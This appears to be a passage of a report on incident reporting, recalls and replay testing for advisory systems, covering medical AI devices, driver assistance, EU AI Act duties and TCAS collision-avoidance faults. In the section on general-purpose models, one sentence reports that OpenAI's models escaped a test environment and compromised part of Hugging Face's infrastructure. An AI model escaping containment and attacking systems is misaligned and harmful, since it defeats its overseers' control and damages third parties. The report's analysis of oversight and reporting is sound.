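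EASA (2026) has also consulted on a third issue of its AI concept paper, with comments due by 12 August 2026. Earlier guidance covered AI that assists people or works with them, and advisory systems belong mainly to these categories. The new issue adds advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present.

Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reports that the first certified applications may include alerts for runway overruns and then traffic detection. According to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, plans to support a traffic detection system with continuous safety assessment once it is in service. The note is second-hand evidence of EASA's intention and does not establish what operators would have to record.

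Many aircraft broadcast their positions, so operators could check a traffic-detection model against an independent record of those broadcasts and count the nearby aircraft it missed, without relying on the crew. The comparison would leave out aircraft with no working transponder, which TCAS cannot detect either. To measure the model's performance on those aircraft, operators would need to keep the sensor data and have people review a sample of it.

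## Incident reports required by law

Most of the surveys, recordings and logs described so far exist because an organisation chose to collect them. The law can also reach organisations that would not volunteer, but a legal duty still depends on someone noticing the event, recognising that the law covers it and telling whoever has to report it. The main sets of rules are:

| Rules | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | What is published |
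|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also a dangerous malfunction | Manufacturers: 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent. Hospitals: 10 working days | Individual reports |
| British medical devices | Manufacturers | An incident that led, or might have led, to death or serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a public health threat | Safety notices |
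| US driver assistance | Manufacturers | A serious crash with the system in use shortly before | 5 days | Crash records, partly redacted |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Death or another listed serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | No duty to publish reports |
| European civil aviation | Pilots, controllers, other staff and their organisations | Events on a fixed list, including TCAS resolution advisories (RAs) | 72 hours | Summaries |

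In European aviation, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots to report any resolution advisory (RA) they receive, without having to decide whether anyone was in danger. The medical rules and the AI Act instead require somebody to connect the system with actual or possible harm, which is difficult when it is unclear whether a person followed the advice.

### MAUDE and its reports on AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain the reporting rules in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. A manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The manufacturer must report these events even if they resulted from user error.

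Hospitals have a narrower duty, which covers deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. If the head-CT tool misses a haemorrhage and the radiologist finds it in time, the hospital does not have to tell anyone. The manufacturer might have to report the miss if it knew about it, but it may never find out. Doctors, nurses and patients can also report voluntarily.

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports made between 2010 and 2023. They state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table does not support the 98% figure. The four largest of its 20 product types account for 776 reports, or 82%, so no four devices can account for more than that.

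The reports are still highly concentrated. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes has 319, and the Dario blood glucose meter, which patients use themselves, has 275. Neither is similar to a tool that alerts staff to a patient in danger, so the totals are of little use for judging such tools. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers may also have more reports because they report more diligently.

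A few reports can be more worrying than many. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which shows staff their patients' heart rhythms and alarms remotely, has only two reports. In both, the system failed to send an emergency alert to the people who should have received it. By contrast, some of the 275 Dario reports describe user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip.

Many reports also lack basic facts:

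| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, because the counts for that field are 610 of 943, or 65%. The comparison may also reflect the two dominant products more than AI in general, since customers who call about a glucose meter are not usually health professionals. Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to fill the gaps. Dario noted in one case that the customer refused to help with troubleshooting, and in another that nobody replied to its messages.

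An earlier study, cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, examined 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 9% described effects on the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. Because these are shares of filed reports, they do not show how often AI devices cause harm.

### AI faults that do not fit the categories

MAUDE classifies each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. Manufacturers filed 91% of the AI reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. They filed only two AI reports as deaths. Both were about the Dario meter, and in both cases the family's account did not indicate that the meter was involved in the death.

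Babic and colleagues also object to classifying a report on HeartFlow, which analyses scans of the heart's arteries, as an "injury". A patient received a negative result, later had serious chest pain and urgently needed a catheter procedure. The company found that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software had not failed, which is why Babic and colleagues consider the category wrong. This objection is weaker than the one about the deaths, because the FDA's rules include user error and the patient's doctors received a wrong result whether a person or a computer produced it. The problem with the category is that it records the outcome but not which step went wrong.

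More fundamentally, one case often cannot show whether a model is faulty. Babic and colleagues point out that a tool may be right to give a patient an 80% chance of a disease that the patient turns out not to have. No single report would reveal poor calibration, worse performance for one ethnic group, or a gradual decline in performance, because these problems show only across many patients.

Staff may also ignore a tool they find useless, and nobody would normally report that as a malfunction. This is a serious gap for an advisory system, which cannot protect patients if everyone ignores its advice.

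The paper proposes that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly update if they have changed the training data or if the conditions of use have changed substantially. The updates would also cover performance, including whether similar patients receive similar results. This reporting would address faults that appear only across many patients, but manufacturers would need those patients' outcomes, which usually stay with the hospital.

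### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is evidence that someone considered a problem serious enough to act on. In the United States, the term covers corrections, such as software updates, as well as removals from the market. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), and the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. The share will probably rise, because the newest devices had been on the market only briefly when the study ended.

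Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Some of the recalls may have concerned the hardware, so the 4.8% can't be read as a rate of AI faults.

Recalls were more common among devices with weaker published evidence. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information. After adjustment for other characteristics, the hazard of recall for devices with missing information was 1.39 times that for devices with a study. The 95% credible interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

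Ren and colleagues conclude that problems with use triggered recalls most often. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such a problem on record (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). However, these records, which come from MAUDE and European safety notices, do not establish why manufacturers recalled the devices. A manufacturer may also issue a safety notice because it is recalling a device, which would create an association even if the notice gave no early warning.

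Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching European notice. The researchers searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports or notices. Manufacturers may have found other faults through their own testing. Either way, a hospital that relied on these registers would have had no warning of about half the recalls.

### Britain's 2025 rules and the FDA's consultation

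New rules on monitoring medical devices took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. They cut the general deadline for reporting a serious incident from 30 days to 15 and require each manufacturer to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on its devices in use. The rules cover all medical devices, including software that meets the legal definition of one.

Manufacturers must also file a trend report on any statistically significant increase in incidents that could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. The table applies the US and British rules to the head-CT tool:

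| Event | US rules | British rules |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses a haemorrhage, but the radiologist finds it | Reportable if the manufacturer considers the miss a malfunction that could cause serious harm next time | Reportable if a fault in the tool might have led to serious harm |
| The tool misses a haemorrhage, the doctor relies on the result and the patient dies | Reportable if the tool may have contributed | Reportable within 10 days if the tool may have contributed |
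| The doctor overlooks a correct flag and the patient suffers serious harm | Reportable if an error in using the tool contributed | Reportable if the tool's design contributed to the error |
| The tool gradually misses more haemorrhages | No single event to report | Possibly reportable as a trend |

The first row depends heavily on the manufacturer's judgement. If a tool is sold as detecting 80% of haemorrhages, the manufacturer can argue that any single miss is expected performance. The trend report is also limited, because its statistics can include only the misses the manufacturer hears about.

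The FDA has considered going beyond individual reports. In September 2025 it asked for public comment by 1 December on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources people use, how they detect drift, what should trigger a reassessment and how clinicians' use of a device affects its results. The request imposed no new duties on manufacturers.

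### Crashes involving driver assistance

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued Standing General Order 2021-01 in June 2021, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or "Level 2" driver assistance. A Level 2 system is only partly advisory because it warns the driver to pay attention or take over, but also steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. The order does not cover systems that only warn, such as a forward-collision alert.

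A crash can be reportable if the Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the driver had just taken over, perhaps after a warning. Reporting doesn't depend on whether the system was at fault, so manufacturers have less room for interpretation than under the medical rules.

An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 gave manufacturers five days instead of one to file the most urgent reports. They also no longer have to report Level 2 crashes whose only reportable consequence was that a vehicle had to be towed away. Crashes remain reportable if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A fall in reports after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new rule rather than safer driving.

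NHTSA's first release of Level 2 data covered July 2021 to mid-May 2022 and contained 392 crashes. Tesla reported 273 of them and Honda 90. Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company automatically, while manufacturers without such a connection may learn of a crash only from a customer's complaint. As with MAUDE, a large count may partly reflect better detection.

NHTSA publishes individual crash records, but manufacturers can ask it to withhold the software version and the description of the crash as confidential business information. Without the version, an outside researcher cannot tell whether crashes increased after an update, and a missing description may hide whether the driver received a warning.

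### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. Its main duties apply to providers, who develop a system or have it developed and sell it under their own name, and to deployers, such as a hospital that uses the system. "High-risk" systems include those for uses the Act lists and those that are safety components of certain regulated products.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for medical advice, because a patient may discover only years later that a tool missed an early tumour.

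Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, whether or not an incident occurs. The data can come from deployers or other sources.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

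The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report and add to it later. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation of the cause.

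The word "indirectly" matters for advisory systems because a person always acts between the advice and the outcome. If a doctor sends a patient home because the head-CT tool found nothing, and the patient dies of the haemorrhage it missed, the tool has indirectly led to the death. The case is less clear if the doctor overlooks a correct flag. The tool did not malfunction, but a regulator could argue that the way it displayed the flag contributed to the death.

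Article 73 does not cover near misses, because the event must have led to one of the listed harms. The British medical rules are broader and include events that might have led to serious harm.

### Which AI Act duties apply now?

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. The postponed duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

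The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on classification, logging and the duties of deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the amendment does not postpone them. On a literal reading, they have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

The two articles require almost nothing from providers of advisory systems yet. They apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply yet, so a provider could reasonably argue that no system is currently high-risk in law.

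A stronger reason is that Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed duties begin, unless a system's design changes significantly from that date. This covers every high-risk system in service today. The main exception is for providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, who must comply by 2 August 2030.

The exemption covers each type and model, not only the units already sold, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. This could leave some systems outside Article 73 for years. Frequent updates would limit the exemption, but the amendment does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

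Two sets of guidance are also missing. In September 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for Article 73 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which includes events from May 2026, describes it as unpublished. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72, with a voluntary template.

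Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have reporting duties separate from those in Article 73. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, report that OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Summaries sometimes confuse the two sets of duties. For example, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of a model's weights, but that deadline comes from the rules for general-purpose models, not Article 73.

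### Medical devices and aircraft under the AI Act

AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale count as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems apply to them from August 2028. For these devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries remain under the EU's medical device law, which sets the same 15-, 10- and 2-day limits as the British rules. A death after a missed haemorrhage is therefore already reportable in the EU, despite the postponement.

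The amendment also allows the Commission to relax some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The requirements it can relax include the logging rules in Articles 12 and 19, but not Article 72, Article 73 or the hospital's duties under Article 26. The Commission must specify any exceptions by 2 August 2027.

Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by the EU's civil aviation law from nearly all of the Act, including Articles 12, 72 and 73. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the 2026 amendment extended this obligation to more parts of aviation law.

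Section 2 includes automatic logging but not post-market monitoring or incident reporting. By contrast, the European Union explicitly requires new rules for machinery to reflect Articles 72 and 73, which cover both. Existing aviation law already makes incident reporting compulsory, but an RA report describes one encounter, and the law does not clearly require a manufacturer to track whether a learned model is getting worse.

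The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies. An advisory system that its manufacturer describes as user assistance still qualifies if its purpose is to prevent risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that warns of an approaching aircraft meets the first condition.

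### Should reporting be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory reporting is that voluntary schemes miss organisations that choose not to take part. The US Army took little part in aviation safety reporting before the Washington collision, and EUROCONTROL's voluntary scheme received no reports of most resolution advisories (RAs). A company that reports honestly can also look worse than a competitor that doesn't report. A legal duty to report reduces that disadvantage if the regulator enforces it.

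However, a legal duty to report does not guarantee useful reports, as the missing fields in MAUDE show. It also gives companies a reason to interpret the reporting criteria narrowly and write as little as possible, since a detailed report could be used against them in court. The medical rules place most of the duty on manufacturers, who often depend on busy hospital staff to tell them what happened.

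Voluntary reports explain events better than mandatory ones. The pilots and controllers who wrote to NASA described unexpected uses of the traffic display that a form based on known faults would probably have missed. But voluntary reports are a poor guide to how common a problem is, as the comparison of European schemes showed.

No study cited here compares similar organisations under compulsory and voluntary reporting rules, so the effect of making reporting compulsory is uncertain. Comparing aviation with medicine is not a fair test, because medicine has no equivalent of the RA downlink.

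Mandatory reporting is easiest to justify when it takes little judgement to decide whether an event must be reported. A resolution advisory (RA), a deployed airbag or an alert that never reached its recipient leaves a record in a recording or log, so an inspector can check whether the organisation reported it. "Malfunction" is a poor reporting trigger for a model that is expected to be wrong some of the time. Regulators could instead require manufacturers to report the model's performance regularly, using outcomes supplied by hospitals.

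Pooling data across hospitals would make such reports much more informative. In the earlier example, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% required about 230 deteriorating patients from each period. A hospital with 10 such patients a month would need 23 months to reach that number, while 50 similar hospitals together would need about two weeks. Pooling could hide a decline at a single hospital, so the manufacturer would also have to report results by site.

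A mixed system could require reports of serious harm, reports of events that a log can identify, and regular performance figures. Near misses and users' explanations would go to a separate scheme that is voluntary and confidential. European aviation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, and its law protects people who report honest mistakes. Hospitals would find such a system harder to run, because linking alerts to outcomes takes staff time and access to patient records. A regulator could start with the few advisory systems whose failure is most dangerous, and check a sample of hospital logs to see how many reportable events the manufacturers had left out.

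## Replaying recorded events to test the advice

Replay means running a recorded event through the system's logic again, either as it happened or with one thing changed. Investigators use it to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the response to it, and engineers use it to test new software on old events before any aircraft carries it.

### How a replay works

In the earlier example, 25 seconds before the closest approach, an aircraft in level flight is told to climb, and its crew responds after 10 seconds instead of 5. Suppose the aircraft is an airliner that passes 385 feet above the other aircraft and 300 feet to one side of it.

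An analyst begins by rebuilding the tracks of both aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) describes this process for French radar data. Software decoded the RA messages, used the callsign and transponder code to find the aircraft in the radar record, and extracted both trajectories. It then filtered out incomplete tracks, military interceptions and duplicates from overlapping radars. Analysts checked the results by hand, and an air traffic control expert restored some military flights under civilian control that the filter had wrongly discarded.

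Next, the analyst runs the TCAS logic on the rebuilt tracks and compares its advice with the recorded advice. If the simulation produces "descend" where the aircraft's unit produced "climb", either the tracks are wrong or the unit did not follow its specification. The analyst has to explain the difference before testing any changes.

The analyst then changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Height difference at the closest approach |
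|---|---|
| None | 385 feet |
| TCAS gives no advice | 50 feet |
| The crew starts to climb after 5 seconds | 510 feet |
| New software gives the advice 5 seconds earlier | 510 feet |
| The other aircraft is 100 feet higher, and the advice is still "climb" | 285 feet |

In this example, warning the crew earlier gains as much height as a faster response from the crew. In the last row, the airliner has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, which tests how much the result depended on luck.

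The "no advice" row is less certain than it looks. The recorded track includes the crew's climb, so the analyst has to remove the climb and assume the airliner would have stayed level. Without the advice, the crew might still have seen the other aircraft, or a controller might have intervened.

### The risk ratio and encounter models

A near mid-air collision is an encounter in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at the same moment, less than 100 feet apart vertically. Without advice, the invented encounter would have been one. The usual measure of a collision-avoidance system is the risk ratio:

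risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

If 200 of 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision without TCAS and 18 do with it, the risk ratio is 18 ÷ 200, or 9%. A perfect system would have a risk ratio of 0%, and one that made no difference would have a risk ratio of 100%.

Those 18 can include two kinds of failure. For example, TCAS might have failed to prevent 12 near collisions that were going to happen anyway, and caused the other 6 by giving advice that brought together aircraft that would have passed safely. Arino, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Final Report on Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe*, found that such induced collisions made up a significant part of the remaining risk and called for serious consideration of them. The risk ratio alone does not show how large that part is.

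Recordings contain too few near collisions to give a reliable risk ratio, so analysts generate more with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they are close together. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes how researchers find encounters in radar tracks, extract variables and model how they depend on one another. A model that drew speed and altitude independently would produce airliners flying at cruising speed just above the ground. Many models use Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each variable depends on the values of others.

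The simulation must also model how the pilot responds. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which describes a way to search for likely failures, uses a simulated pilot who follows realistic random commands until a resolution advisory (RA) arrives, then changes vertical speed according to a response model. If a second RA follows, the pilot continues to obey the first until the response delay has passed. An RA that reverses the first shortly before the closest approach may therefore come too late to help.

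Some sets of test encounters are useful for finding weaknesses but don't represent ordinary traffic. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) used one such set, designed around hovering aircraft, alongside a US model built from nine months of radar data. A risk ratio calculated from a special set does not estimate the risk in everyday flying, where such encounters may be rare.

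### The same advice with three different pilots

ICAO's manual gives risk ratios for three modelled pilots:

| Pilot's response | Risk ratio | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Slow and weak | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Strong | 6.3% | 93.7% |

The slow, weak response leaves seven times as much risk as the standard one, so a few pilots who respond that way can strongly affect the result. If one pilot in ten did so and the rest responded in the standard way, the overall risk ratio would be 14.4%, and the slow, weak responders would account for 44% of the remaining risk.

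The strong response has the lowest risk ratio, but it causes much larger deviations from the assigned altitude, which can bring the aircraft close to a third one. The risk ratio covers only encounters between two aircraft, so it cannot show on its own that pilots should respond more strongly.

Given these figures, investigators cannot judge the advice from outcomes alone. Good logic will produce bad outcomes if crews respond weakly, and a test with ideal pilots will not reveal an instruction that real pilots misunderstand. Replaying an event with the standard response helps to show whether the problem lay in the logic or in the crew's response. If the aircraft would have passed safely in the replay, investigators should examine the crew's response and the reasons for it, including the wording and display of the advice. If the aircraft would still have come too close, the advice itself is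 suspect.

Arino and colleagues estimated that collision-avoidance systems cut the risk of collision in European airspace by a factor of about three, or a risk ratio of roughly 33%. They examined imperfect pilots and surveillance as well as the logic, so their ratio should be higher than the 9.0% for an ideal pilot. They also found that a pilot who always responded slowly but accurately could cut the risk by a factor of more than two and a half.

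The choice of pilot model therefore needs evidence. Raynaud and Arino (2006), in *Final report on the safety of ACAS II in the European RVSM*, based their model on onboard recordings from four European airlines. About 90% of those pilots responded, and when instructed to change vertical speed, they generally came close to the standard response. EUROCONTROL's later radar study found much poorer compliance. The four airlines may have had better crews than average, and the two studies judged responses differently. Simulations based on the airlines' recordings could make TCAS look safer than it is across all traffic.

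### The reversal fault in TCAS II

ICAO's manual sets out a four-step process for reviewing problems with collision-avoidance systems. Work on two problems in TCAS II version 7.0 shows what such a review involves. Engineers identified the problems, estimated the risk, designed corrections and then had to get the corrections installed in aircraft.

The more dangerous problem, which engineers labelled SA01, concerned reversals. A reversal changes "climb" to "descend", or vice versa, when the first advice is no longer working. Version 7.0 allowed only one reversal per encounter, and did not allow it while the aircraft were at the same altitude and both changing height. If one crew obeyed a "descend" advisory and the other aircraft descended at the same rate, the two remained at the same altitude, so the logic blocked the reversal that could have separated them.

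EUROCONTROL researchers predicted this fault by simulation early in 2000. It contributed to a serious accident over Yaizu, Japan, in 2001 and to the collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, which killed all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. At Überlingen, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were converging at 36,000 feet when a controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Its TCAS then instructed them to climb, but they kept descending. The Boeing's crew correctly followed TCAS instructions to descend and then to descend faster. The aircraft stayed at nearly the same altitude until they collided at 34,890 feet. EUROCONTROL concludes only that reversing the TCAS instructions might have prompted action to avoid the collision.

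Monitoring found eight other European cases in five years, all with severe losses of separation, but only once investigators were looking specifically for this fault. Searching for crews that disobeyed an RA would not have been enough, because the fault can also occur when the other aircraft has no TCAS and its crew therefore receives no RA.

The second problem, SA-AVSA, began with an earlier attempt to fix the wording. In version 6.04a, some crews misunderstood "Reduce climb" as an instruction to climb. Version 7.0 replaced it with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which did not specify the direction of the change. Some displays were also confusing. Several European airlines found that crews unintentionally did the opposite of what was instructed in close to 5% of these advisories.

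A 2003 event in France shows how replay can isolate this kind of error. An Airbus A320 was climbing at about 3,300 feet per minute towards a level 1,000 feet below another A320. TCAS advised the climbing crew to reduce their rate to 1,000 feet per minute, but they increased it to more than 6,000. The aircraft overshot its assigned level by 1,200 feet, and the two passed 300 feet apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally. When EUROCONTROL replayed the encounter with the correct response, the climbing aircraft levelled off as planned and the other received no RA. The calculated advice was therefore sound, but the crew misunderstood how TCAS presented it.

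### Estimating the risk from four events

To update the risk, EUROCONTROL searched British and French recordings from 2009. They covered about 3.4 million flight hours and contained 1,268 RAs after filtering. Analysts found two SA01 events and two SA-AVSA events, and added them to those already known. They then multiplied the frequency of each type of event by the probability that one would end in a collision:

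collision probability = (100 ÷ vertical miss distance) × (500 ÷ horizontal miss distance) × 0.1

The distances are in feet. The first two terms compare the observed miss distances with the limits for a near mid-air collision, and the last assumes that one near collision in ten is an actual collision. On average, aircraft in SA01 events had passed 150 feet apart vertically and 0.9 nautical miles, or about 5,470 feet, horizontally. That gives a collision probability of about 0.6%. EUROCONTROL's results for all known events were:

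| | SA01: blocked reversal | SA-AVSA: misunderstood advice |
|---|---|---|
| Events per million flight hours | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Probability that an event ends in collision | 0.59% | 0.14% |
| Collisions per billion flight hours | 7.2 | 2.6 |

The combined rate for the two problems is 9.8 collisions per billion flight hours. Based on 14 million flight hours a year in Europe, EUROCONTROL calculated that this would mean one collision every 7.5 years, with a 95% range of 5 to 11 years. The combined rate is about ten times the tolerable rate for catastrophic events caused by equipment, which is one per billion flight hours.

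This estimate is less certain than its range suggests. The events and flight hours listed in the study give about 1.0 SA01 event per million hours, not 1.2, which would lengthen the estimated interval between collisions from 7.5 years to about 8. The choice of method matters much more, since EUROCONTROL acknowledges another method that gives probabilities a quarter as high, or one collision in about 30 years. Even that is about 2.5 times the tolerable rate, so both methods support a correction.

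The four new events also needed interpretation. Both SA01 events involved military aircraft. EUROCONTROL included one of these events, involving a pair of transports in approach training, because the aircraft were flying under procedures similar to civil ones. It labelled both SA-AVSA events only as "possible" in its diagrams, since radar cannot show what the crews understood.

Using only the events from 2008 and 2009, the estimate was one collision every 9.5 years, with a range of 4 to 28 years because there were so few events. Almost all of the improvement came from a lower estimated risk from misunderstood advice. SA01 events had become less frequent, but the aircraft in them had passed closer together, so the estimated collision risk from these events hardly changed. EUROCONTROL also suggests that a less aggressive search may have missed some events, so the fall in frequency might not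 be real.

### Correcting the fault in version 7.1

Version 7.1 changed the reversal logic in two ways. It monitors whether the aircraft's vertical speed agrees with the advice, and it better predicts when two aircraft will remain at the same altitude. If it detects either problem, it relaxes the conditions for a reversal so that one can come earlier. Version 7.1 also replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". EUROCONTROL had concluded that better training would reduce opposite responses but not eliminate them.

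The correction took a long time to reach aircraft. Ten years after researchers predicted the reversal fault, EUROCONTROL was still calling for rapid implementation of version 7.1. According to IATA's *SIRM Insights*, which discusses data from April 2022 to March 2024, only about 56% of states in the Africa and Indian Ocean region had requirements for version 7.1. Some aircraft in the other states may carry it anyway, but no national rule requires it.

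Radar data cannot easily confirm that the new wording helped. EUROCONTROL's later study, under its more lenient rule, classed under 1% of responses to level-off advisories as opposite. However, the 2009 radar data, from before the change, had also shown opposite responses to only 0.3% to 0.4% of "adjust vertical speed" advisories, compared with 5% in the airlines' own recordings. A fair comparison would need the same kind of recordings from before and after the change, judged by the same rule.

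### Replaying European encounters with ACAS Xa

EUROCONTROL's 2022 validation of ACAS Xa, the next system, tested for the reversal fault. It included encounters of both SA01 types and a set resembling Überlingen, in which one pilot does not follow the advice.

The validation's safety results came from modelled encounters. Recorded encounters were used mainly to test whether the system would be acceptable in daily operations, for example whether it would give unnecessary advice. Analysts ran both ACAS Xa and TCAS II version 7.1 on the same encounters, so differences in the traffic could not explain differences in the advice.

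The radar tracks used to build the model contained pilots' responses to TCAS II. Where a recorded RA message showed that TCAS had intervened, EUROCONTROL removed the effect of the RA from the track. Otherwise, the simulation would have added the new system's advice on top of manoeuvres that pilots made only because of the old one.

ACAS Xa performed better overall, but the replay also revealed weaknesses:

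- TCAS II was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system, although the difference was much smaller than the overall benefit of ACAS Xa.
- ACAS Xa caused more altitude deviations of over 300 feet.
- Against aircraft without a collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa failed to give a traffic advisory at least 5 seconds before the RA in 104 encounters, compared with 71 for TCAS II.

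The third weakness may matter more than the simulation could show, because the standard simulated pilot takes 5 seconds to respond whether or not a traffic advisory came first. A real pilot without that warning may take longer. EUROCONTROL recommended that training material mention the late traffic advisories and the very close encounters without an RA.

The recorded set was also limited because EUROCONTROL included an encounter only if at least one of the two systems produced an RA in simulation. The set can therefore show where the systems disagree, but it omits any encounter in which both wrongly failed to produce an RA.

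### What a learned model needs for replay

Replaying an event through a learned model requires the model's original inputs. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) tested neural networks that detect other aircraft and pass their positions to a collision-avoidance system. The researchers trained four versions and ran them on 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision without action. In one encounter, the basic version led to a near collision, while versions trained to avoid the most dangerous errors prevented it. One of these detected the other aircraft sooner and more often.

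These encounters were simulated, and the aircraft flew in straight lines, so the results do not show how the networks would perform in real traffic. They do show that a replay has to start from the original sensor data. If an aircraft's log held only the positions that the network had estimated, investigators could not test whether a new network would have detected the other aircraft earlier.

The vendor also has to keep a frozen copy of each version it has released, including the software that prepares the inputs. If only the current version is available, a replay can show what that version would recommend, but not why an earlier one failed.

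The output must also be repeatable. Some models, including many that generate text, choose their output partly at random and can give different advice for the same case. If such a model misses a dangerous drug interaction in 30% of runs, a single replay has a 70% chance of giving the right answer, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the incident was a logging error. The investigator should reproduce the original random settings if the log contains them, or run the case many times and report how often the model fails.

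The invented ward patient who collapsed at 04:10 without an alert shows what a medical replay can establish. If the frozen version again gives a score of 0.31 from the inputs stored at 01:00, just below the threshold, the hospital can test some changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 0.30 | Alert at 01:00 |
| Score the patient again when the laboratory releases the lactate result at 01:20 | Score of 0.42 and an alert at 01:20 |

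An alert at 01:20 would have given staff 2 hours and 50 minutes before the collapse. The replay cannot show whether they would have used that time well. In aviation, the analyst can assume a standard pilot and calculate the aircraft's path from its speed and acceleration, but there is no standard nurse to assume in a hospital, and nobody can calculate precisely how a patient would have responded to earlier treatment.

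The hospital's own logs give some evidence of how staff would have responded to an alert. If night staff responded to 60% of similar alerts within half an hour, assuming that rate is better than assuming an immediate response to every alert. Clinicians can estimate a range for the effect of treatment, but only a trial could test those estimates properly.

A correction that would have helped one patient should also be replayed on all the other patients' records. If a month of stored scores shows that a lower alert threshold would have found 5 more deteriorating patients but produced 300 more alerts, staff would have answered 60 extra alerts for each extra patient found. Stored scores are enough to test a new threshold, but testing a new model requires every patient's stored inputs.

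## Classifying events by need, response, cause and severity

A replay can show how close two aircraft would have passed if a crew had responded sooner. Before an airline or a hospital can count such events, a reviewer has to reduce each one to a few labels. One label is not enough, because four questions about the same event have separate answers:

- **Need:** was there a danger that called for the advice?
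- **Response:** did the person do what the advice asked?
- **Cause:** what led to the event?
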